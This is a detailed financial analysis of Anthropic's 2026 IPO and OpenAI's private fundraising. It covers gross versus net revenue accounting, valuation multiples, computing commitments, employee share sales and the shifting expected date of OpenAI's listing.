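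Under US accounting rules, how a model developer records sales made through a cloud company depends on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. If the developer controls it, the developer is the "principal" and uses gross accounting, recording the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. If the cloud company is the principal, the developer uses net accounting, recording as revenue only the money the cloud company passes on.

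It isn't always obvious who controls the service when one company makes the model and another runs the data center and bills the customer. Accountants look at who is responsible for making the service work and who sets the price, among other things. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

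Suppose a hospital pays $1,000 to use an AI model through a cloud company. The cloud company keeps $200, and the developer spends $400 on computing to serve the hospital.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $1,000 | $800 |
| Cloud company's share, as an expense | $200 | None |
| Computing | $400 | $400 |
| Left over | $400 | $400 |
| Left over, as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |
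| Value at 20 times revenue | $20,000 | $16,000 |

The developer has the same $400 either way, but an investor who applies the same multiple to both revenue figures will get a valuation 25% higher from the gross figure. To get the same valuation from both, the investor has to use a lower multiple for gross revenue.

Gross accounting can also improve the gross margin. Anthropic counts its cloud partners' share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Gross margin is calculated before subtracting marketing costs, so in the hospital example it would be 60% with gross accounting ($600 of $1,000) and 50% with net accounting ($400 of $800). Operating profit is safer to compare because it is calculated after subtracting both marketing costs and the costs included in gross margin.

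Anthropic's prospectus confirms that the company records cloud-marketplace sales gross, as *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes. The evidence that OpenAI counts some partner sales net is weaker, because it comes from press reports rather than published accounts. OpenAI also reportedly leaves out some cloud sales, so readers can't convert its revenue to Anthropic's method without knowing how large those sales are.

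Converting Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's method is easier. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would reduce its revenue by 6% to 10%. If cloud companies keep about 16% of what they sell, that range implies that roughly 40% to 60% of Anthropic's sales go through them. Anthropic's July run rate would drop from $65 billion to about $60 billion, still some $20 billion more than OpenAI's in August. The accounting therefore explains only a small part of the gap, and most of it comes from Anthropic's higher sales.

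The SEC's letters to Anthropic, which could become public from about the middle of December, may show how the company defended its method.

### What Anthropic's accounts showed

Investors got their first detailed look at Anthropic's finances in late September, when Reuters saw its draft prospectus. Anthropic had audited revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, about 12 times as much as the year before. It lost $42 billion, but *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that $34 billion of that was an accounting charge. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the operating loss at more than $8 billion.

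Anthropic therefore lost about $1.75 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, slightly more than OpenAI's $1.60. The two figures diverged widely in 2026.

| January to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion | $22.4 billion |
| Operating loss | $1.3 billion | About $35 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $0.04 | $1.57 |
| Revenue in the third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
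| Growth from the second quarter to the third | 47% | Almost 50% |

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, via Sacra, and OpenAI's come mostly from leaks. The difference in operating losses is far too large for accounting choices to explain. Anthropic's core business also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it used in those nine months.

Anthropic went from heavy losses to roughly breaking even in less than a year, which gives OpenAI's supporters some reason for optimism. But Anthropic did so by multiplying its quarterly revenue by about 3.6 between the first and third quarters. OpenAI's revenue rose by 75% over the same period, and its costs rose almost as fast.

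Some coverage made Anthropic look much less healthy. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) described it as "nowhere near profitable". Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of this came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares, and a rise in their value counts as a loss, as it did with OpenAI's warrants. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reported its first operating profit in the second quarter.

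The accounts also show that Anthropic's reported run rates were a good guide to its actual sales. Its second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion works out at $46 billion a year, almost exactly the run rate reported in May. Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion works out at $68 billion a year, a little above the July rate. This is mildly encouraging for anyone relying on OpenAI's run rates, though the two companies' figures came through different sources.

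Anthropic's growth was slowing, however. Its quarterly revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after rising by 144% in the second. Forlini (2026) called this slowdown sharp in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*. The company added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second, and estimated that price cuts had cost it about $600 million. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some donations, fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity.

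### Contracts for computing, and customers who can leave

Anthropic has a version of OpenAI's computing problem. The total commitments in its prospectus grew with almost every version that became public:

| Date | Computing and related commitments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | $518 billion | Draft seen by Reuters, via Dina |
| October 26 | $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable | Public S-1, via Tully |
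| November 2 | $895 billion | First amendment, via Sacra |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven infrastructure contracts in the October total. The November figure is broader because it includes short-term commitments, leases that haven't started and contracts Anthropic signed after September. Part of the increase therefore comes from a change in what the total covers, although Anthropic was clearly still signing large deals weeks before it sold shares.

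About $448 billion of Anthropic's November total falls due before 2031, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Bernstein estimated OpenAI's commitments through 2030 at $614 billion. These commitments equal about $6.60 for each dollar of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and about $15 for each dollar of OpenAI's. The two totals don't cover exactly the same things, but OpenAI is clearly counting on more growth relative to its size.

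Anthropic has still made risky spending commitments. It must pay about $70 billion in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Williams concluded that Anthropic's annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments.

Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, less than 2% of its own commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stressed that customers can leave at any time. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, saw this revenue as directly exposed to falling prices. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

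### Anthropic's first day on the Nasdaq

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26 and began trading on November 19. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic would sell 97% of the shares, and existing shareholders would sell the rest and keep the proceeds from those sales.

Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to charge $83 a share, above the top of its range. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. At that price, the total implies about 980 million shares, so Anthropic must also have sold more shares than planned. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported that the company set aside up to 20%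 of the shares for individual investors.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, 34% above the offering price of $83. They briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, then fell to about $95 in the afternoon. They closed at just over $97, up 17%, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). At that price, investors who had bought in the offering had a combined paper gain of nearly $14 billion.

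Sacra put Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion, while Tangermann put it at more than $1.3 trillion. If Anthropic was worth at least $2 trillion at $114.99 a share, it was worth at least $1.44 trillion at the $83 offering price, which is consistent with Sacra's figure. Tangermann's figure may be based on the earlier price range or exclude shares that employees can still acquire. Based on Sacra's figure, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the first day's close.

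Whether this was a success depends on what it is compared with. The offering price valued Anthropic at about 55% more than the $965 billion that private investors had agreed to in May. But in late October, Tully had reported that people expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion and an offering of about $100 billion, and Anthropic fell short of both. Some of the shortfall may have had little to do with Anthropic, because Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before and investors were already uneasy about how much money was going into data centers.

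Anthropic's market valuation was also based on trading in a small part of the company. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that only about 5% of Anthropic's shares were in the offering and that most other holders couldn't yet sell, although employees could sell 10% of theirs on the first day. When so few shares can be traded, a few eager or nervous buyers can move the price a long way. Analysts at the investment bank Needham set a price target of $150, which would value Anthropic at about $2.7 trillion, more than 50% above its value at the close.

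### What Anthropic's price implies for OpenAI

The simplest comparison applies the multiples from Anthropic's listing to OpenAI's revenue. The table does this with third-quarter revenue multiplied by four ($67.8 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI) and with the latest run rates ($80 billion and $50 billion).

| | At Anthropic's offering price | At its first close |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's multiple of third-quarter revenue | 22 | 26 |
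| Implied value of OpenAI | $885 billion | $1.03 trillion |
| Anthropic's multiple of its latest run rate | 19 | 22 |
| Implied value of OpenAI | $940 billion | $1.10 trillion |

These values are slightly too low, because Anthropic reports revenue gross, which makes its multiples lower than they would be under OpenAI's method. Reducing Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10% to correct for this raises the range for OpenAI to between about $940 billion and $1.2 trillion. A valuation of $1 trillion is then reasonable if investors value a dollar of OpenAI's revenue as much as a dollar of Anthropic's, while $1.25 trillion requires them to value it more.

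People Forlini interviewed in October gave two reasons why they might. OpenAI's revenue growth seemed to be speeding up while Anthropic's slowed, and OpenAI had a much stronger consumer business. Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital pointed to its brand, and Jonathan Tower of the venture firm Catapult thought this could lead to higher margins. OpenAI also had 100,000 advertisers signed up for ChatGPT, a source of income that Anthropic has publicly ruled out for Claude.

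The argument about growth no longer holds up well. OpenAI's run rate was flat from the end of September to the end of November, while Sacra's estimate for Anthropic at the end of October was 18% above its third-quarter average. The consumer argument holds up better. Losing a handful of large customers could seriously hurt Anthropic, while OpenAI's millions of separate subscribers can't all leave at once. But the brand will help margins only if advertising or new subscriptions bring in more than free users cost.

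OpenAI's losses are the main argument for giving it a lower multiple. Anthropic can cover its current operating costs from sales, while OpenAI has to keep raising money, which dilutes its shareholders. At a multiple one-third below Anthropic's, OpenAI would be worth between $590 billion and $730 billion on the figures in the table, below the valuation private investors paid in March. The right discount is uncertain, but it wouldn't have to be extreme to erase OpenAI's gains in value since March.

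Shareholders' lack of control is less likely to hold the price down. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board, yet investors bought a record amount of stock. OpenAI's shareholders would have even less say over the board, since its Foundation appoints every director. PitchBook (2026) considered Anthropic's structure simpler than OpenAI's, so OpenAI may have to explain more to investors.

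Anthropic also had the advantage of listing first. Tangermann called it the first company devoted exclusively to AI to go public, and investors who wanted such a stock in November had no alternative. If OpenAI lists in 2027, fund managers can choose between the two or sell one to buy the other. By then Anthropic should have reported at least one more set of results, and a fall in its margins or share price would probably lower what investors will pay for OpenAI.

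## Private funding and employee share sales before the listing

In March 2026, OpenAI raised 50% more from private investors than Anthropic raised that November in what was then the largest IPO ever. Private investors can do much of what an IPO does, by putting new money into a company and buying stock from employees who want cash. OpenAI used them for both, at rising prices, until the autumn of 2026, when it sought $30 billion and struggled to raise half of that.

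| Date | Deal | Amount | Valuation | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SoftBank buys employees' shares | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | Employees |
| March 2025 | Funding round | Up to $40 billion, in stages | $300 billion | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Outside investors buy employees' shares | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Employees |
| March 2026 | Funding round | $122 billion, in stages | $852 billion | OpenAI |
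| August 2026 | OpenAI buys employees' shares | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Employees |
| November 2026 | First part of a funding round | About $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI |

### How a private round works

US law lets a company skip SEC registration if it sells shares only to investors who are presumed able to protect themselves. Most of these investors are institutions, such as venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and other companies. Individuals generally qualify if they earn more than $200,000 a year or own more than $1 million, excluding their home. But once about 2,000 outside investors hold a company's stock directly, it has to publish regular accounts, much as a listed company does. Companies often avoid this by pooling many individuals' investments in one fund, which normally counts as a single shareholder.

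The company negotiates a share price with one or a few lead investors, and other investors can accept that price or not invest. The value of all existing shares at that price is the "pre-money" valuation, and adding the new cash gives the "post-money" valuation. In March 2026, investors agreed to put $122 billion into OpenAI at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. This made the post-money valuation $852 billion and gave them about 14% of the company.

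*OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that a round at $1.5 trillion would roughly double OpenAI's last valuation of $730 billion. That figure excludes the $122 billion that investors put in during the March round. With that money included, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when the round closed, so someone who held shares then would gain at most 76% at the new valuation.

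The headline amount of a funding round is often what investors have promised, and the company may wait months to receive all of it. Investors pay and receive their shares at a "close", and a round can have several. When OpenAI announced its $40 billion round in March 2025, $10 billion was available immediately and the rest was due by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2025). A signed commitment binds the investor if the company meets the conditions in the contract, but an informal promise isn't binding and the investor can reduce it if the market falls.

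Investors who buy shortly before an IPO also risk paying more than the public does. Some ask for a ratchet, a clause that gives them extra shares if the IPO price is below the price they paid. If a fund invests $1 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and the company lists at $1 trillion, the fund's shares are worth $800 million. A full ratchet would give it 25% more shares, enough to get back to $1 billion, and would dilute the other shareholders. Late investors in the payments company Square had paid about $15.50 a share and used such a clause when it listed at $9 in 2015. Other investors negotiate a right to block a listing below a certain price.

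It isn't publicly known whether any of OpenAI's investors have these protections. If everyone in a $20 billion round had a full ratchet and OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, the extra shares would be worth about $4 billion, or 0.4% of the company. That would dilute other shareholders only slightly. A ratchet would matter more for interpreting the $1.25 trillion valuation, because investors would be buying protection against a lower listing price along with the shares, and would presumably pay less for the shares alone.

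### Employee sales up to October 2025

OpenAI pays its staff partly in stock that they can't sell on an exchange. The company has arranged tender offers, in which a buyer offers many employees the same price at once, so that they can turn some of it into cash. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was to lead one at a valuation of $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank's offer at the end of 2024 was open only to people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier.

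The October 2025 sale was much larger. Employees had planned to sell about $6 billion of stock, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). OpenAI then raised the maximum to $10.3 billion, but employees sold only $6.6 billion, CNBC reported in a story that Newsio (2025) republished. The buyers included Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, T. Rowe Price and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund. OpenAI received none of the money, according to a TechCrunch extract in Briefly's *OpenAI is the world's most valuable private company after private stock sale*.

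More than 600 people sold shares, according to Particle's *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people reached it. Those 75 would have sold $2.25 billion, about a third of the total. The others averaged roughly $8 million each, well below the limit, so employees probably chose to keep most of the stock that went unsold. That stock was worth more five months later, when new investors valued the company at $730 billion before adding their own money, 46% more than in October.

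CNBC reported an October valuation of $500 billion, which is consistent with the value OpenAI gave the Foundation's stake later that month. Particle's figure of $400 billion is probably a mistake.

### The $122 billion round of March 2026

The March round was probably the largest in Silicon Valley's history, according to *OpenAI's $852 billion valuation faces investor scrutiny amid strategy shift, FT reports*, a Reuters story published by Dunya News. Large companies supplied most of the money, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. Financial investors supplied the final $10 billion or so, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz, MGX, D.E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price led that part.

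OpenAI had received less than a third of the $122 billion by the end of March, judging from its cash. Its cash and securities rose from about $40 billion to just over $73 billion in the first quarter even though it burned $3.7 billion, so about $37 billion must have come in. Some of that could have been loans or other funding. SoftBank was still paying its share in instalments. Amazon had paid in full by the start of August, according to a Wallstreetcn headline that appears alongside 李's *IPO前再套现*.

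Sarah Friar said in an interview that the money gave OpenAI "a lot of flexibility" (quoted in *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*, a Financial Times story in The Irish Times, 2026). With so much capital on the way, OpenAI could wait for a good moment to list.

By mid-April, some of OpenAI's own backers were questioning its valuation. The company had redrawn its product plans twice in six months, first in response to Google and then to Anthropic. Jai Das, president of the investment firm Sapphire Ventures, called OpenAI "the Netscape of AI", after the early web browser company that Microsoft overtook. Das had invested in neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so his criticism is less telling than the complaints from OpenAI's shareholders, who had a financial interest in the valuation holding up.

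### OpenAI buys its own shares

By August 11, OpenAI had completed another employee share sale, of about $7 billion, at the March valuation of $852 billion. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that this time OpenAI bought the shares itself, with no outside buyers. 赵 emphasized in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口* that the money came from OpenAI's own balance sheet.

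When a company buys shares from its employees, its cash and its number of shares both fall, whereas neither changes when an outside investor buys them. OpenAI spent about as much on this purchase as it received from customers in the whole second quarter, and bought back about 0.8% of its stock.

A buyback at a fair price leaves the value of each remaining share unchanged. OpenAI's $7 billion cash payout reduced the company's value by that amount, but it also reduced the number of shares proportionally, so each remaining holder owned a slightly larger fraction of the company.

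OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it cancelled the shares it bought back or kept them to give to employees later. Either way, the purchase offsets some of the dilution from paying staff in stock. The buyback was roughly equal to OpenAI's share-based pay for the first nine months of 2026, which came to about $7.1 billion. The comparison is inexact because accountants don't necessarily value stock awards at the latest share price.

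赵 took the price as a sign that OpenAI's valuation hadn't changed much since March. The price is weak evidence of that, because no outside investor had to agree to it. OpenAI had also been planning the offer since the March round, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Five weeks after news of the sale, investors were offering to value the company at $1.2 trillion. At the price OpenAI set in the autumn, the shares it had bought for $7 billion would have been worth about $10 billion. That gain went to the remaining shareholders instead of the employees who sold.

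Still, employees had good reasons to sell. Someone with stock options may have to pay to exercise them and then owe tax on the gain before selling any shares. Javier Avalos, who runs Caplight, which tracks private share trading, said many OpenAI employees had held fully vested stock for some time, meaning they no longer had to keep working there to earn it. Companies at that stage come under pressure to offer staff some cash. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been cracking down on unauthorized sales, such as transfers through special-purpose funds, which made official tender offers more important.

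The buyback should slightly reduce how many shares employees sell after an IPO. Those who most needed money for a house or a tax bill could get it in August and won't have to sell as soon as their lock-up ends. But $7 billion is small compared with what employees probably still own. If current and former employees hold even a tenth of OpenAI, their stock was worth about $85 billion at the August price.

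Some employees may also have kept their shares because they expected a better price at the IPO, which would only delay their sales. 金融界 suggests that this happened at Anthropic, where employees sold less stock earlier in the year than the $5 billion to $6 billion worth that investors were reportedly willing to buy.

### The autumn round

Investors started the next round of talks. On September 15, the Financial Times reported that some of them had discussed investing at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. A day later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion because of growing demand for Codex and its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A source told Bloomberg that extra money could let the company list a quarter or two later. OpenAI could also use the money to buy more startups, according to Dina.

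By September 29 OpenAI was seeking to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion before the new money, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). At that valuation, investors would have received about 2% of the company for $30 billion.

On October 8, the Financial Times reported a run rate about $20 billion below the figure circulated in September, and AI stocks fell later that month. OpenAI first cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion. On October 30, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also cut its funding target to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments. The Nasdaq fell 2.9% that day, leaving it 7.8% below its October 6 record, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

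OpenAI wanted to finish raising funds before Anthropic listed, because both companies were seeking money from similar investors. It had set an October 30 deadline for commitments. The Financial Times expected investors from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, to contribute the most. Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to take part, and the newspaper later named SoftBank as another expected investor. Wealthy individuals would be able to buy shares afterwards at the same valuation.

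The Emirati investment came with an option for OpenAI to lease new computing capacity in the region, which makes the $1.25 trillion valuation harder to interpret. The investors may have accepted a higher share price for the chance of a large tenant for the region's data centers, and OpenAI may have wanted the capacity as much as the cash.

### What had closed by early December

OpenAI had received about $11 billion by Friday, November 6, according to unnamed people cited in 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026). They expected the rest over the following weeks, for a total of up to $20 billion. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) also reported the $11 billion figure that day, and Friar said that the round was still open.

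Six days later CNBC put the amount at $15 billion, according to a post on X reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). But on December 1 the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, again reported about $11 billion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit and was finding it hard to raise the rest.

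The lower figure is the better estimate of what had closed. The Financial Times reported it more recently and had several sources, and it matches the November account of money already received. The $15 billion may have included about $4 billion that investors had promised but not yet paid. A little more money may also have come in after the first close. Either way, OpenAI had not reached its reduced target of $20 billion.

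OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to a report by The Information that Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, also covered. At that rate, the $11 billion it raised would last about three months, and the full $20 billion would have lasted about five. OpenAI had also spent about $7 billion buying employees' shares in August, so the two deals together added only about $4 billion to its cash.

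### Weak demand or a higher price

Friar said the round valued OpenAI at almost one and a half times its March valuation. The increase from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion is 47%, or 44% if the $1.25 trillion includes $20 billion of new money. Few companies gain that much in about seven months, but OpenAI's revenue run rate had roughly doubled since the March round.

The final valuation was also slightly above the $1.2 trillion that investors had proposed in September, before AI stocks fell. OpenAI had hoped for $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, but nobody is known to have bought shares at either valuation. On this view, OpenAI asked for too much, settled near the original offer and still got a much better price than in March.

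However, a valuation depends on how much stock investors will buy at that price. OpenAI sold less than 1% of itself for $11 billion but couldn't quickly sell another 0.7% to bring the total to $20 billion, even after lowering the price and extending the deadline. It had never had to try so hard to sell stock. When it raised $8.3 billion in August 2025, investors wanted five times as much stock as was available, and some early backers were annoyed at how little they got.

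Many of the likely buyers in the autumn already owned shares. MGX, Andreessen Horowitz, Coatue and SoftBank had all joined or planned to join the March round. Existing shareholders have a reason to keep OpenAI supplied with cash, and an extra reason to accept a high price, since it raises the paper value of the shares they already own. For SoftBank, with a stake of about 13%, the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion is worth roughly $50 billion on paper. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, and that none of the adviser's wealthy clients had shown interest.

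Those clients had good reasons to stay away, since they would be buying shares they couldn't easily sell, a few months before an IPO that might offer the same shares for less. Anyone who wanted AI stock could instead buy Anthropic on the Nasdaq and sell it the next day. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*).

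Some of the weakness probably had little to do with OpenAI. Investors were worried about AI spending in general, and about stricter regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Anthropic's IPO also raised more than $80 billion in November, some of it presumably from funds that might otherwise have bought OpenAI stock.

But investors were also frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and how fast it was spending money. Their main concern was its valuation, followed by its ability to raise cash, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). OpenAI told them to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026, and said it had nearly 100 million paying customers. Even so, it was still short nearly half of the $20 billion at the start of December. Investors who held back after hearing the forecast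 may not have believed it, or may have thought the price already assumed it.

The evidence of weak demand is therefore a better guide to the listing than the higher valuation. To sell 5% of its stock at a $1.25 trillion valuation, OpenAI would have to find buyers for more than $60 billion of shares. Most of those buyers would get no computing deal and have no existing stake to protect. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improved.

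## Why the expected date moved from 2026 to 2027

OpenAI had already given up on listing in 2026 by the time it was struggling to sell shares privately. The first listing date anyone reported was also 2027, although news stories in early December called the change a delay. In October 2025, unnamed people said that Sarah Friar had told associates the company was aiming for 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025). Some of its advisers thought it could list around the end of 2026. A spokesperson said the company couldn't possibly have set a date, because an IPO wasn't its focus.

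### From 2027 to 2026 and back

The advisers' earlier date became the common expectation in January 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter. According to The Decoder's summary of that story, *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*, OpenAI was talking informally with banks and had hired a chief accounting officer, Ajmere Dale, and a head of investor relations, Cynthia Gaylor. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing on June 8, Quartz (2026) still mentioned a possible autumn listing, again citing the Journal.

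Two days later, a message from Sam Altman to employees leaked. He wrote that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year" and that many things could move the date within that range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* (2026), which cites The Information. The range ran to June 2027, so it allowed for a listing after 2026.

The New York Times reported on June 25 that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 (recounted in Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Fortune). The next day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might wait until after Anthropic's debut (cited in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August, Friar told employees to expect a similar date, or an earlier one if the business kept growing fast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, citing CNBC).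 The most recent date, the first half of 2027, comes from a December 1 Financial Times story summarized by the Taiwanese site Newtalk (*傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, 2026).

| Date | Who | Expected timing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Friar, to associates | 2027 | Unnamed people, via Reuters |
| October 2025 | Some advisers | Possibly late 2026 | Unnamed people, via Reuters |
| January 29, 2026 | Wall Street Journal | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Unnamed people, via The Decoder |
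| June 8 | OpenAI | Undecided, "it may be a while" | On the record |
| June 8 | Wall Street Journal | Possibly autumn 2026 | Press report, via Quartz |
| June 10 | Altman, to staff | "Within the next year" | Leaked message, via PYMNTS |
| June 25 | New York Times | Leaning towards 2027 | Press report, via Ma |
| June 26 | Bloomberg | As late as 2027, perhaps after Anthropic | Press report, via Dina |
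| August 19 | Friar, to staff | 2027, or sooner | Leaked by two people, via Dina |
| September 11 | Altman | "Not 2026" | On the record, via Ma |
| November 4 | Greg Brockman | Ready in 2027 | On the record, via Kitson |
| December 1 | Financial Times | First half of 2027 | Unnamed people, via Newtalk |

OpenAI had filed a draft with the SEC, so the outlets that wrote in mid-August that it was preparing to list were right. The draft only made a 2026 listing possible, but il Giornale still expected one that year, seven weeks after the New York Times had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027.

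Friar mentioned the 2027 date at an internal meeting in August, and two unnamed people passed the remark on, although Dina wrote that it put the date "on the record". Estrada (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Altman gave the first on-the-record confirmation in September, and took his statement to mean an IPO in "2027 or later".

Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing eleven weeks before EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) presented the date reported in December as a shift from an earlier expectation of 2026. Only "first half" was new. It is more precise than anything OpenAI had said publicly and, if anything, earlier than "2027 or later". No executive has publicly committed to it. If the date holds, spring is more likely than January, because from about mid-February the prospectus will need audited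 results for 2026.

### The case for listing in 2026

In January, OpenAI's executives worried that waiting would let Anthropic list first, according to The Decoder. Nolan (2026) explained in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* why the order might matter. People who wanted to bet on AI could buy Nvidia or a company like CoreWeave, but otherwise they mostly had to buy Microsoft or Alphabet, which also have much older businesses. The first big AI developer to list could therefore attract most of the pent-up demand, especially from individual investors.

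Anthropic also expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI, so OpenAI would probably list second and with worse accounts. The gap turned out wider than feared in January. Newtalk reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $13.5 billion for OpenAI, and that several investors in both companies thought OpenAI was in the weaker position.

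Still, listing first would have protected OpenAI from this comparison only briefly. Reuters had seen Anthropic's draft prospectus by late September, and a fund manager deciding whether to buy OpenAI shares in October or November would have had Anthropic's figures. OpenAI might have raised more money by going first, but it would have had to publish its losses earlier.

The need for capital also favors an early listing. In 2025 OpenAI was considering an IPO that would raise at least $60 billion, Reuters reported. Listed shares would help it pay for larger acquisitions. It also planned to sell bonds, but according to Newtalk, none of the large rating agencies had rated its debt by December 2026, which makes borrowing expensive. A company can get a rating without listing, though lenders might be more comfortable once it has published several years of accounts.

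Employees had their own reasons to want an IPO soon. Nolan suggested that people rarely quit just before their shares become easy to sell, and that new recruits might join hoping to sell theirs shortly after the listing. OpenAI's $7 billion purchase of employees' shares in August weakened this argument by giving them some cash without an IPO.

SoftBank's shareholders seem to have expected an early listing. After the June reports, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13%, and those of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley slipped, Dina reported. SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI, and listed shares are easier to sell or borrow against, so an early listing could suit SoftBank even if it wasn't best for OpenAI.

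Losses alone didn't rule out an IPO in 2026. Amazon listed in 1997 and lost money for years after that, as Nolan noted, though it never burned cash on OpenAI's scale. The market also looked favorable in January. The Journal had linked OpenAI's timing to a general revival of IPOs, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*, and bankers thought 2026 could be a blockbuster year.

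### The case for waiting

Friar told staff in August that the IPO was "a milestone, another fundraise". If it is only that, a company with plenty of cash has little reason to hurry. Friar said the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility on timing.

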